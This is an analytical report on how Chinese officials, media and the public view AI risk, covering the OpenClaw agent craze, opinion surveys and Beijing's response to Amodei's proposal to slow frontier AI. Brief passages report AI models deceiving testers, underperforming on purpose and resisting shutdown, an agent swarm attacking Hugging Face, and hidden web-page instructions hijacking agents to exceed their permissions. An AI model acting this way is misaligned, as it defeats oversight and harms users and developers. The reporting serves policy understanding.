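| 5. Disruption of social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, and laws that lag behind |
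| 6. Transformation of warfare | AI picks targets and supports decisions in the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States |

In all of these except the fifth, the danger is mainly a person or state using AI against China. The fifth concerns biased or unaccountable systems rather than machines with aims of their own. Chen comes closest to discussing loss of control when he describes fully automated cyber conflict, "AI against AI", but he presents it as a weapon that other countries have.

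Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concludes that Chen sees AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), in the French journal Le Grand Continent, goes further, reading the essay as a sign that the Party worries most about keeping political control.

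The order of Chen's list is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Political security also comes first in the rules for chatbots, so a minister would be expected to put it first. Most of the list also follows from his ministry's job of catching spies and protecting the state from foreign enemies. What he left out is more informative. The CAC runs the magazine that published the essay and also guided the work on the framework, yet the two texts, published a day apart, describe very different risks. Officials in Beijing evidently had no single list of AI risks to follow.

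Chen's proposals start with the Party's leadership. He wants a platform to supervise AI safety, better early warning and regular guidelines for companies and government departments, according to HK01. The Singaporean newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* reports that he also wants research on chips and other core technology, stronger laws, public education and international cooperation. More domestic chips would make China less dependent on the United States, but they would also let Chinese companies train more capable models. Only the supervision platform and early warning would clearly help against an AI that acts on its own, and only if they are designed to detect it.

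### Xi's July speech

President Xi raised the subject himself at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to a *People's Daily* article, *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026), he asked, "When machines begin to think, how should humans live with them?" He also asked how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions, and how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. The preface to version 3.0 promises to look for answers to "four questions of the times", which are probably the ones Xi asked.

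According to Singapore's *Straits Times*, Xi also spoke about keeping AI under human control, as he had in his 2023 initiative. This statement commits officials to very little, but it gives them political cover. For example, a regulator who wants a rule against models that resist shutdown can now present it as an answer to the president's question.

In the same speech, Xi opposed stretching the concept of national security, Business Standard reports. He was presumably referring to American export controls, and Chen repeated the complaint in his fourth category. TC260 also lists the export controls of "individual countries" among AI's inherent safety risks, in the same chapter as models that deceive their testers. A cut in chip supply can make a system less reliable, but it is a trade dispute rather than a defect of AI. Chips will therefore probably come up if an American negotiator proposes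 to discuss "AI *anquan*".

### Control and speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (September 2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, interprets the official debate as one between control and speed. If Lee is right, officials mainly disagree about how tightly the state should supervise AI and how fast the country should develop it, and fear of AI escaping all human control plays a smaller part than it does in San Francisco.

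CNA finds that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable, and that they trust standards, regulation and state oversight to contain its risks. Much of the other evidence fits this finding. TC260 calls development the first priority and then sets out dozens of risks to contain, while Chen wants political security and faster work on chips. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the lack of open dissent to control rather than consent. That explains why few people in China openly challenge official views, but it doesn't show what officials believe.

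The evidence that the government cares about more than its own authority comes mostly from the technical documents. If it cared only about its authority, it would have little reason to warn that models do worse on purpose in tests, because such a model threatens its developer under any political system. The May policy on agents and Wang Lihong's remarks are evidence of the same kind. After the Third Plenum of 2024, an expert interviewed by China Media Project already saw the leadership moving away from treating AI governance mainly as the management of public opinion. The day after version 3.0 came out, the Foreign Ministry cited it when asked about American warnings and spoke of preventing AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026).

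An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, went further than any of these texts in November 2025. It warned that humans could lose control of AI as it approaches superintelligence, and proposed international emergency procedures under the United Nations, including a halt to risky experiments. But AI Safety in China notes that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, and none discussed its safety. The regulator evidently allowed the experts to raise the subject, though the leaders who spoke at the conference were not yet paying attention to it.

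Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control", which can mean the state's control over people or people's control over machines. Many measures serve both, so they don't show which kind officials had in mind. A registry of agents, for example, helps engineers find an agent that has gone wrong and helps police find out who was running it. Tests for deception and resistance to shutdown are better evidence of concern about controlling machines, because they do little for censorship. Lee's reading fits Chen's essay well, but version 3.0 requires a third element, the worry that neither the state nor anyone else will be able to stop the machine.

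Brian Tse of Concordia AI describes the difference between the two countries more mildly, telling CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Tse promotes cooperation between the two sides, so he has reason to stress what they share. The documents partly support his view, since an American safety researcher would recognise nearly everything in version 3.0's box on shutdown and deception. But the differences in priority are large, and someone who ranks loss of control below data leaks will not slow down a laboratory to prevent it.

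### The military

There is little public evidence on the armed forces. The arms control white paper calls for people to keep control of weapons and for military AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". It also calls for quality checks and plans for dealing with risks, and reaffirms China's commitment to avoid an AI arms race, according to AI Safety in China. Governments write such papers for foreign readers, and this one doesn't specify what human control involves, for example whether a commander must approve every strike or can merely switch on a system that then chooses its own targets.

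Chen's sixth category sounds less cautious. He writes that whoever can use algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield, and that AI is moving from a supporting role to a key one. This describes a competition that China must not lose, and it gives commanders a reason to spend less time on approval. Neither Chen's passage nor the summary of the white paper indicates how the Chinese military tests its systems or who has the authority to shut one down during a war.

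## Public opinion and the OpenClaw warnings

While Chinese officials were drafting rules for AI agents, many people in China were installing one called OpenClaw at home. This open-source agent runs on the user's own computer, where it can read files, send messages and carry out commands by itself. Its logo is a red lobster, so people called setting it up "raising a lobster" (养龙虾). They then heard about the risks of a product they were using, rather than risks predicted in a forecast.

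On a Friday in March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued with their laptops outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install OpenClaw, according to Sinica's *Afra Wang on Liangzhu, China’s Vibe-Coding Capital*. A Beijing software engineer said that his 77-year-old father had also asked for a "lobster", the nickname for an OpenClaw agent. Xinmin Weekly (2026) reports that the entrepreneur Fu Sheng demonstrated his agent to 550,000 livestream viewers. The agent updated a website in two minutes and told his WeChat contacts, and so many people visited that the site went down. Cities such as Hefei and Shenzhen issued policies to support "lobster-raising", according to Qi (2026) in *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent*.

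### The lobster manual

Officials began issuing warnings before the queues formed. The table lists the warnings in order, based on Concordia AI and Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | The industry ministry's database of software flaws | "Relatively high security risks" in some versions |
| About a week before the manual | CNCERT, the national cybersecurity response team | Hidden instructions on web pages, misunderstood commands, malicious plugins, known flaws |
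| 17 March | Ministry of State Security | The "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" |
| 22 March | CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China | Separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers |
| Later | The standards committee TC260 | A draft guide covering everything from installation to removal |

The state security ministry's manual named four risks, according to NOWnews' *科技圈瘋養龍蝦、輝達推NemoClaw！中國國安部發「安全養殖手冊」*, which cites The Paper. Attackers could take over the computer, steal personal data, or use the agent's social media accounts for fraud and false information. They could also exploit flaws in the software to make the agent exceed its permissions and steal secrets, which would be much harder to notice than an ordinary computer virus.

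The manual told users to check whether outsiders could reach the agent's control panel, whether it had too many permissions, and whether its plugins came from a trustworthy source. It also told them to encrypt sensitive data and limit what the agent could do, according to am730's *OpenClaw爆紅 國安部發布「龍蝦安全養殖手冊」*. The Hong Kong financial site etnet adds that users should keep a log of the agent's actions and preferably run it in an isolated environment. The ministry wanted users to turn the agent into a law-abiding and productive "digital employee" (数字员工) and did not ask anyone to give it up.

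All four risks involve an attacker, although the first also covers data that the agent destroys by mistake. A notice on a Chinese university's website, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, warns that an agent that misunderstands an instruction may delete emails, business data or passwords, or send them to strangers, and that small or outdated models are especially prone to this. Such accidents are a minor form of losing control of an AI. The notice also warns against paid installers, who may steal from the customer.

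The warnings reached a wide audience. The phrase "safe lobster farming manual" passed 1 million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. By comparison, Duff put the readership of all Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* at over a million. Forwarding an article takes more interest than opening it, though it doesn't prove that anyone changed their settings.

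It is harder to tell whether the warnings put people off. Am730 reports a wave of uninstalling before the manual came out and attributes it to worries about the risks. By early summer, some home installers were getting more requests to remove OpenClaw than to install it, according to Sinica. But Xinmin Weekly also lists high running costs among the agent's drawbacks, and the technology site 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) describes an installation too complicated for beginners. Its headline, from the end of August, calls the lobster nearly out of fashion. Some people probably removed OpenClaw because they had grown bored with it or because it cost too much to run.

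*Security calls for safe-clipping 'lobster' claws* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, praised the OpenClaw craze as proof of how readily the Chinese market takes up new technology, but also called for better security. Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, said that a good agent should be an "honest risk communicator" and not just a flashy tool that can do everything. Concordia AI expects the episode to speed up work on standards for agents. If it does, the episode would be a clearer case of influence on policy than any of the Western essays, and more like the case of the food couriers.

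### How optimistic the surveys are

The queues for an AI agent suggest that the Chinese public is hopeful about AI, and international surveys support this. The table lists three comparisons with the United States, newest first.

| Survey | Statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Microsoft, September 2026 | AI will mostly help people in my country | 93% | 36% |
| Ipsos, in circulation by November 2025 | AI has more benefits than drawbacks | 83% | 39% |
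| KPMG, 2025 | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |

The Gallup survey covers 37 countries (Diego-Rosell, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, 2026). Interviewers questioned at least 1,000 people in each, with margins of error between 2.2 and 4.9 percentage points. They asked about AI's effects only when people had heard of AI (ABC Color, *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA*, 2026). In China, 93% also expected AI to improve their own daily lives.

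China looks less exceptional in this survey than a comparison with the United States suggests. Vietnam came close, with 91% on both questions. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, and that seven rich Western countries dominated the list of the most worried. An explanation of Chinese optimism therefore has to explain Vietnam's optimism too, and much of the gap with the United States may exist because Americans are unusually pessimistic.

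*Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026) cites the KPMG survey of 47 countries, and SAN's *Most wealthy nations are scared of AI, but one is really excited* cites the Ipsos poll. Across the three surveys, the American figure ranges from 35% to 39% and the Chinese figure from 69% to 93%. The surveys used different samples and dates, but question wording probably explains part of the Chinese range. The lowest Chinese figure comes from the question that mentions risks, and the highest from the one that asks whether AI will help or harm the country.

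The answer options also affect the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% of Americans chose it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Many Chinese respondents might also choose a middle answer if they had one. All five American surveys found more pessimists than optimists, though the size of the gap varied with the wording. The Chinese majority is similarly consistent across the three surveys in the table, but its exact size means little.

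### Jobs, misuse, weapons and extinction

People who expect AI to do more good than harm may still fear losing their jobs to it, but there is little evidence of how common this fear is in China. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey on military AI, 938 Chinese respondents rated the claim that AI will greatly expand China's economy at 5.4 on average, on a scale where 7 means strong agreement. But an economy can grow while many people lose their jobs. Bai Guo, a professor who studies the digital economy in Shanghai, told The New York Times that unemployment caused by AI still felt remote to Chinese consumers. This is one person's impression, and state media had already announced a government plan on AI and employment.

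In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a small study of Germany and China, Chinese participants rated the risk that criminals will misuse AI highest, at the maximum of 100% on a scale from -100% to 100%. They rated both AI that surpasses human intelligence and AI that supervises private life at 40%, while the Germans rated the latter at 73%. Every Chinese participant who rated criminal misuse chose the maximum, and the other scores are round fractions such as a third. This suggests that only a handful of people rated each statement, so the ranking is weak evidence at best. It is consistent with the warnings about OpenClaw, in which the danger is usually a person with bad intentions.

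*Beyond Killer Robots* has larger samples and a question closer to loss of control. Its Chinese respondents agreed, at 5.5 out of 7, that machines must never decide over life and death without human control. But they also rated the appropriateness of a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved at a mean of 5.0 out of 7. These answers are hard to reconcile. Respondents may have thought of the enemy units as equipment, or some may tend to agree with whatever they are asked in a survey. Such a tendency would also inflate the Chinese figures on AI's benefits.

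None of these figures measures views on human extinction, and the Gallup questions are a poor substitute. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, explain that abstract definitions of AI confused people in test interviews, so Gallup defined it through everyday uses, such as writing text or answering questions, and named well-known tools. A Chinese respondent who says that AI will mostly help the country is probably thinking of a chatbot. They could give the same answer even if they thought a future superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone, because "mostly help" means only that they consider help likelier than harm.

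Gallup held 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, and extinction came up without prompting. One man in South Africa, who was proud of ChatGPT and called it his fifteenth employee, also said, "This thing is gonna kill us". Because none of the interviews took place in China, they don't show how Chinese people understand the questions.

Older evidence on Chinese scholars is now mainly of historical interest. Zeng Yi's survey on strong AI predates agents such as OpenClaw. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wrote in 2015 that he saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain", a machine that surpasses the human brain. He expected people to know by 2025 whether such a machine was possible. His article shows that some Chinese scientists took the possibility seriously long before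 the current debate, but it doesn't show how many agreed with him.

### How far to trust the answers

Online surveys miss people who aren't online and tend to overrepresent educated city dwellers. In China that could raise the share of optimists, because city dwellers use more AI-equipped services, or lower it, because office workers have more reason to fear for their jobs. A survey limited to people who have heard of AI also excludes everyone else, however well it samples.

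Political caution may also distort the survey answers. The government promotes AI as a national project, so a question about whether it will help people in China can sound like a question about government policy. Respondents who doubt that it will help may not want to tell a stranger. If caution affected only the national question, more Chinese respondents should have been positive about the country than about their own lives, where a complaint is less political. The two figures are the same, so caution either affects both answers or has little effect on them.

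Researchers could measure sensitive opinions about AI with a list experiment. They would give half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "AI will do people like me more harm than good". Respondents would say only how many statements they agree with. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of the second group would hold the sensitive view, and interviewers would not know which of them did.

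Even honest answers may reflect something other than hope. Sinica's episode discusses whether the 93% is partly acceptance, or a fear of missing out, in a country where people can't protest against a data centre. Afra Wang, a journalist who covers Chinese technology, visited a business that charges members 3,000 yuan a year to learn how to make money with AI, and met a security guard who ran a coding agent on his phone during his shift. People like him may expect AI to improve their lives because they are learning to use it, but also fear what will happen to those who don't.

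### Growth and everyday use

A common explanation is that Chinese people have seen their lives improve as new technology arrived. The economy of the Pearl River Delta, the factory region around Shenzhen, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001, according to the magazine Asterisk. Wang's grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock so her children would get to school on time, and delivery drones now fly over her apartment. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* looks further back, to the role of science and technology in rescuing China from foreign aggression and internal collapse.

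The survey data give this idea some indirect support. Ipsos found that people in poorer countries were generally more optimistic, with 70% of Mexicans and 36% of the Dutch seeing more benefits than drawbacks in AI. But poverty alone doesn't produce optimism, since Afghanistan and Malawi are near the pessimistic end of the Gallup survey and rich Singapore is near the top. Recent growth fits the data better, because Singapore and Vietnam, like China, became much richer within living memory. Bangladesh is an exception, with decades of fast growth and a pessimistic public. A better test would compare older Chinese people, who remember poverty, with younger ones who grew up with smartphones and now face a difficult job market.

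The New York Times suggests that people also like AI because they meet it everywhere, from driverless taxis to free chatbots in shopping apps. In almost every country Gallup surveyed, the heaviest users were the least anxious, though optimistic people may be more willing to use AI in the first place. Use explains the differences between countries less well. Only 12% of Vietnamese respondents use AI every day, compared with 23% of Americans, yet the Vietnamese are far more hopeful.

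### Trust in the state

Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because the government wouldn't allow anything harmful. Lily Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) extends this confidence to the largest dangers: if an AI escaped, Beijing could pull the plug, shut down the internet and arrest those responsible. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* adds that the authorities showed their power during the pandemic by locking down entire cities.

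This explanation rests on interviews, because none of the surveys discussed here measures whether the people who trust regulators most are also the most optimistic about AI. People may also trust regulators more than the rules justify. NDTV points out that the rules don't require testing whether AI systems can help with chemical or biological weapons. A blackout would also be a crude remedy for software that spreads. The university notice reports more than 340,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the open internet worldwide, and Beijing can't switch off the ones abroad.

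The state also influences what people hear. Censors have deleted posts about crashes of self-driving cars, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, English workers who smashed machines two centuries ago. China allows no independent trade unions, which in the West are among the loudest critics of AI. The 93% could come from confidence in good rules or from hearing too little about bad outcomes, and a survey only about AI can't show which.

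### Culture and religion

Kuo also offers a cultural explanation, that the Chinese see AI as part of nature rather than a destructive force. According to a Russian summary by the news site Minval, the head of AI safety at Concordia AI told her that Chinese culture stresses the "unity of heaven and humanity". In this view, technology is a companion, and the story of Frankenstein, whose creature turns on its maker, seems foreign.

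Other writers draw on mythology. Zhu, in *Move Like Heaven, Hold Like Earth*, contrasts Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods, with a Daoist woodcarver who empties his mind before he works. *DO AIS LONG FOR A SELF-GENERATING WORLD?* argues that people who make a thinking machine don't trespass on divine territory, because in Chinese myth no single God created everything.

These essays include no survey data, and writers can find support in Chinese tradition for either welcoming or rejecting new technology. Big Think notes that the Mohists, an ancient school of thinkers close to craftsmen, argued against the Confucian ideal of passing on old knowledge instead of creating new things, while some Daoist texts appear to reject machines.

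The Gallup results also fit poorly with the religious version. More than two-thirds of respondents in Nigeria and Israel said AI would mostly improve daily life, although most Nigerians are Christians or Muslims and most Israelis are Jews, and all three religions teach belief in a creator God. Inside China, Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi grew up with the same myths as other Chinese people and still warn of extinction. Culture may affect which stories people tell about AI, but nobody has shown that it explains the Chinese figures. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about nature, religion and AI and checking whether their answers correlate.

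### Exposure to warnings

Perhaps Chinese people are calm about AI because they have never heard the case for alarm. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the reverse argument about Americans in November 2025. In a post reproduced by the crypto exchange MEXC, he blamed their pessimism on "propaganda money" from billionaires who support effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk.

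Chinese readers who follow technology have clearly heard the warnings. Duff's readership figures show that they read the Western essays, and mainstream media also report extinction warnings. In September 2026 the state-run *Global Times* retold an American report in which three Anthropic researchers feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. In *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, Cowhig (2026) translates the version on another state newspaper's website, which called the researchers' concerns "chilling".

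These readers are familiar with the warnings but still don't agree with them. ChinaTalk reports that after the blog post by DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu spread that month, users of Zhihu and Xiaohongshu dismissed Dario Amodei's talk of major risks as an alarmist dead horse. Scarce computing power may help explain why engineers at Chinese laboratories stay calm, but it seems unlikely to explain the reaction of commenters who distrust Amodei and are angry at an American company.

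These users are self-selected, and most of the Chinese public may still have heard little about the risk of extinction from AI. Researchers could test the effect of exposure by showing the *Global Times* article to a random half of a Chinese sample and then asking everyone the same questions. They could also attribute the warning to Amodei for some readers and to Yao for others. If only Amodei's name made readers dismiss it, distrust of American companies would matter more than ignorance of the argument.

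## How China answered the American calls to slow down

Within four days in September 2026, the *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by the *People's Daily*, covered two warnings from Anthropic about losing control of AI. It reported three Anthropic researchers' fear of human extinction without objecting, but called an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "Cold War playbook". Amodei also wanted to slow China down, and the official Chinese replies dealt mostly with that part of his essay.

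### 8 to 16 September

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; Axios reports the fears of three of the company's researchers | – |
| 10 September | – | *Global Times* relays the Axios report |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier"; Elon Musk and Sam Altman support him | First summary appears within an hour |
| 13 September | Amodei defends his plan on CBS | *Global Times* editorial; state security minister's essay |
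| 14 September | President Trump calls the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" | *China Daily* editorial; first Foreign Ministry reply; AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |
| 15 September | House Speaker Mike Johnson rejects a moratorium | Second Foreign Ministry reply |
| 16 September | – | *Global Times* article on the American debate |

Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of gambling with everyone's lives in a rush towards superintelligence that can improve itself. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Rediff. The *Global Times* report, which Cowhig translates, had "Doomsday Warning" in its headline but said the researchers had not warned of an imminent high-level threat. In the newspaper's account, the warning had nothing to do with China.

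### What Amodei proposed

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for improving AI's abilities more slowly. The first is that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer because AI is doing more of the work of building its successors. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

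He wants to slow AI development without halting training. First, outside evaluators would work inside every leading company with nearly the same access as employees, and he has committed Anthropic to this. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

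China comes in at this last stage. HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車*, a technology article on a Hong Kong site, lists four levels of ambition for a global agreement:

1. a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
2. common tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before a model's release;
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the talks that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles;
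4. a worldwide slowdown or pause, which Amodei considers unlikely in the near term.

Meanwhile, he wants Washington to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports his view that the United States should "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and should act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wants to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

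Amodei treats these measures as a condition for slowing down. American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, or Chinese projects would overtake them, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). He expects the measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* counts three paragraphs in the essay on chips and one sentence on sharing accident data with Beijing.

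### The editorials and the ministries

According to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, the *Global Times* editorial accepted that rapid AI progress could lead to a loss of control and called this a problem for all humanity. It objected that Amodei wanted to put China in a chokehold (卡脖子) first and negotiate a joint slowdown later. This fairly describes how he wants to use the American lead, but he also writes that his steps need not be taken strictly in order, so talks with Beijing could start at once.

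ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists the three measures the official Chinese newspaper objected to: the ban on selling chips and chip-making machines, the campaign against distillation, and better protection of model weights against theft. Calling the last one containment is odd, since any company would want to prevent theft, and stolen weights could also end up with criminals.

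The *Global Times* also published a news report, carried in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which says that Amodei described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". His full phrase, quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), was "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". Omitting "the autocratic country" removes an insult and turns a comparison among autocracies into praise that Amodei never gave. The result resembles the softened Chinese versions of his January essay, although this report was meant to criticise him.

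*China Daily* called the support from Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to CNA.

The Foreign Ministry's tone changed within a day. On 14 September, when asked about Amodei's essay, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. On 15 September, when asked about the dangers that American experts had described, he called on countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" against losing control. His tone probably changed because only the first question was about a plan to restrict China.

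It is less clear whether the Commerce Ministry replied to Amodei. Stan reports that the ministry called his essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". KPBS says the ministry was responding to a warning by three American security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. KPBS's account is more plausible, because the ministry defended distillation as common practice and accused the American government, not a company.

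The dispute over distillation may also have sharpened the reaction to the essay. Two days before it came out, Anthropic had reported that actors linked to Alibaba used 151 million interactions with its Claude models to try to copy their abilities, according to Qubit.

### American dominance

The main Chinese charge is that a slowdown would preserve American dominance. Amodei's writing suggests that this is one of his aims. He says a coordinated strategy would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

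Amodei's statements don't support the claim that safety is only a cover for holding China back. He states both aims openly, and someone who wanted only to hold China back could have asked for chip controls without inviting inspectors into his own offices, where their findings could embarrass Anthropic as it prepares to go public. Even so, Amodei has an obvious commercial interest in the restrictions on China, because cheap Chinese open-weight models compete with Anthropic's products.

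Trump made the opposite charge, that slowing down could let China overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, suggests that Beijing was closer to the truth about the effect. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for the models they learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

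Limiting the computing power of American companies would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each step took ten times as much, for example, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall behind by only about a third of a step. These estimates rest on the assumption that Chinese companies stay short of chips and keep depending on American advances.

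In a second *Global Times* article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts say that American executives who want to slow down and officials who refuse both aim to contain China. But if both a call for a slowdown and its rejection count as evidence of containment, no American position could count against the experts' claim.

One of the experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down, and said that each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. His prediction is easier to check, because evaluators with access to the companies could find out whether he is right.

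### A global framework without China

*China Daily* wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". This is true, but Amodei uses "global" only for an agreement that includes countries such as China. The criticism applies better to his plan for coordination among democracies. If American companies set the standards under that plan, Beijing would later have to negotiate over rules it had no part in writing.

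Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, asked: if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

China's answer depends on how ambitious the proposal is. China could ban AI-designed biological weapons or agree on common tests without receiving any American chips. A speed limit on AI self-improvement would be harder to accept, because a country that is behind would be agreeing to catch up more slowly, or not at all.

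Verification would be difficult even if China had helped to write the rules. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but CNA notes that China has not proposed this for its own developers.

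### Exclusion and loss of control

The *Global Times* warned that excluding China would raise "trial-and-error costs" and the risk of losing control of AI. A plausible reason is that Chinese developers who never hear about an American accident may repeat it. Amodei (2026) comes close to this view in his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that with many actors able to build powerful AI, the dangers depend heavily on each developer's safeguards. That is a reason to share good safeguards with Chinese companies too.

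The New Indian Express adds a theoretical argument based on a model of a two-player race by KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. According to the newspaper, Amodei describes a case in which the leader pauses while the trailing player sprints to overtake it. In the model, this sprint ends when the trailing player comes to fear a catastrophe more, and a shortage of chips doesn't end it.

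This supports the *Global Times* on sharing information, but it doesn't show that chip controls are useless. A developer with fewer chips may still move slowly even if it wants to go faster, which would give the leader more time. The controls could therefore reduce the danger for a few years while making Beijing less willing to agree on anything. Amodei accepts this tradeoff, while the *Global Times* mentions only the drawback.

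The attack on Hugging Face gives the Chinese side a practical example. According to CNA, the company analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Hugging Face could download the model regardless of relations between the two governments, so the example shows the value of open models more than that of official cooperation.

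### The United Nations

Guo said on 15 September that no country or company can find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role. Amodei would accept the first point, since two of his three steps require others to join in, but he and Guo differ over who should write the rules.

Each side's choice of forum favors that side. Amodei prefers to start with democracies, where American companies dominate. China has a veto in the UN Security Council, and President Xi has promoted an AI governance framework among developing countries. The UN could give an agreement more legitimacy than a group of rich countries could. But nearly 200 governments are unlikely to agree within the 6 to 12 months that worry Amodei, and only two countries produce the most capable models. Beijing evidently didn't insist on using only the UN, because it was also preparing to discuss AI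 with Trump later that month.

### Chinese researchers and technology media

The researchers in the *Global Times* report talked mostly about Amodei's motives. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that once people believe a company's technology will decide the future of civilisation, the company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its value rises. He also said long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously.

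Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. She is vice dean of the institute headed by Xue Lan, who signed the 2025 call for a conditional ban on superintelligence. A journalist looking for a Chinese supporter of stricter limits could have found one at the same institute. The newspaper's article therefore shows which opinions it wanted to print, but is weak evidence of how common those opinions are among researchers.

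The newspaper also took much of its criticism from the United States. It cited the BBC, The Atlantic and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya for the suspicion that Amodei wants to concentrate power in his own company. Chinese state media used the American debate selectively, much as technology outlets had done with American forecasts.

Those outlets reacted more calmly to the new essay. The columnist 瓦砾村夫 (2026) summarized it neutrally in *Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同*, published on Sina Finance shortly before midnight in Beijing, and noted that Coxon's resignation post had passed 160 million views. 龙 retold the CBS interview at length for Wallstreetcn in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. The site translated "pace the frontier" as stepping on the brakes (踩刹车), which is stronger than Amodei's wording, and also covered fears that a slowdown would hurt AI shares.

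The technology article on HK01 described the same contradiction as the *Global Times*, but presented it as a dilemma rather than the plot the newspaper had alleged. It argued that everyone may know the car is going too fast, while nobody wants to be the first to take their foot off the accelerator. HK01 is a Hong Kong site, so the article is weaker evidence of mainland opinion.

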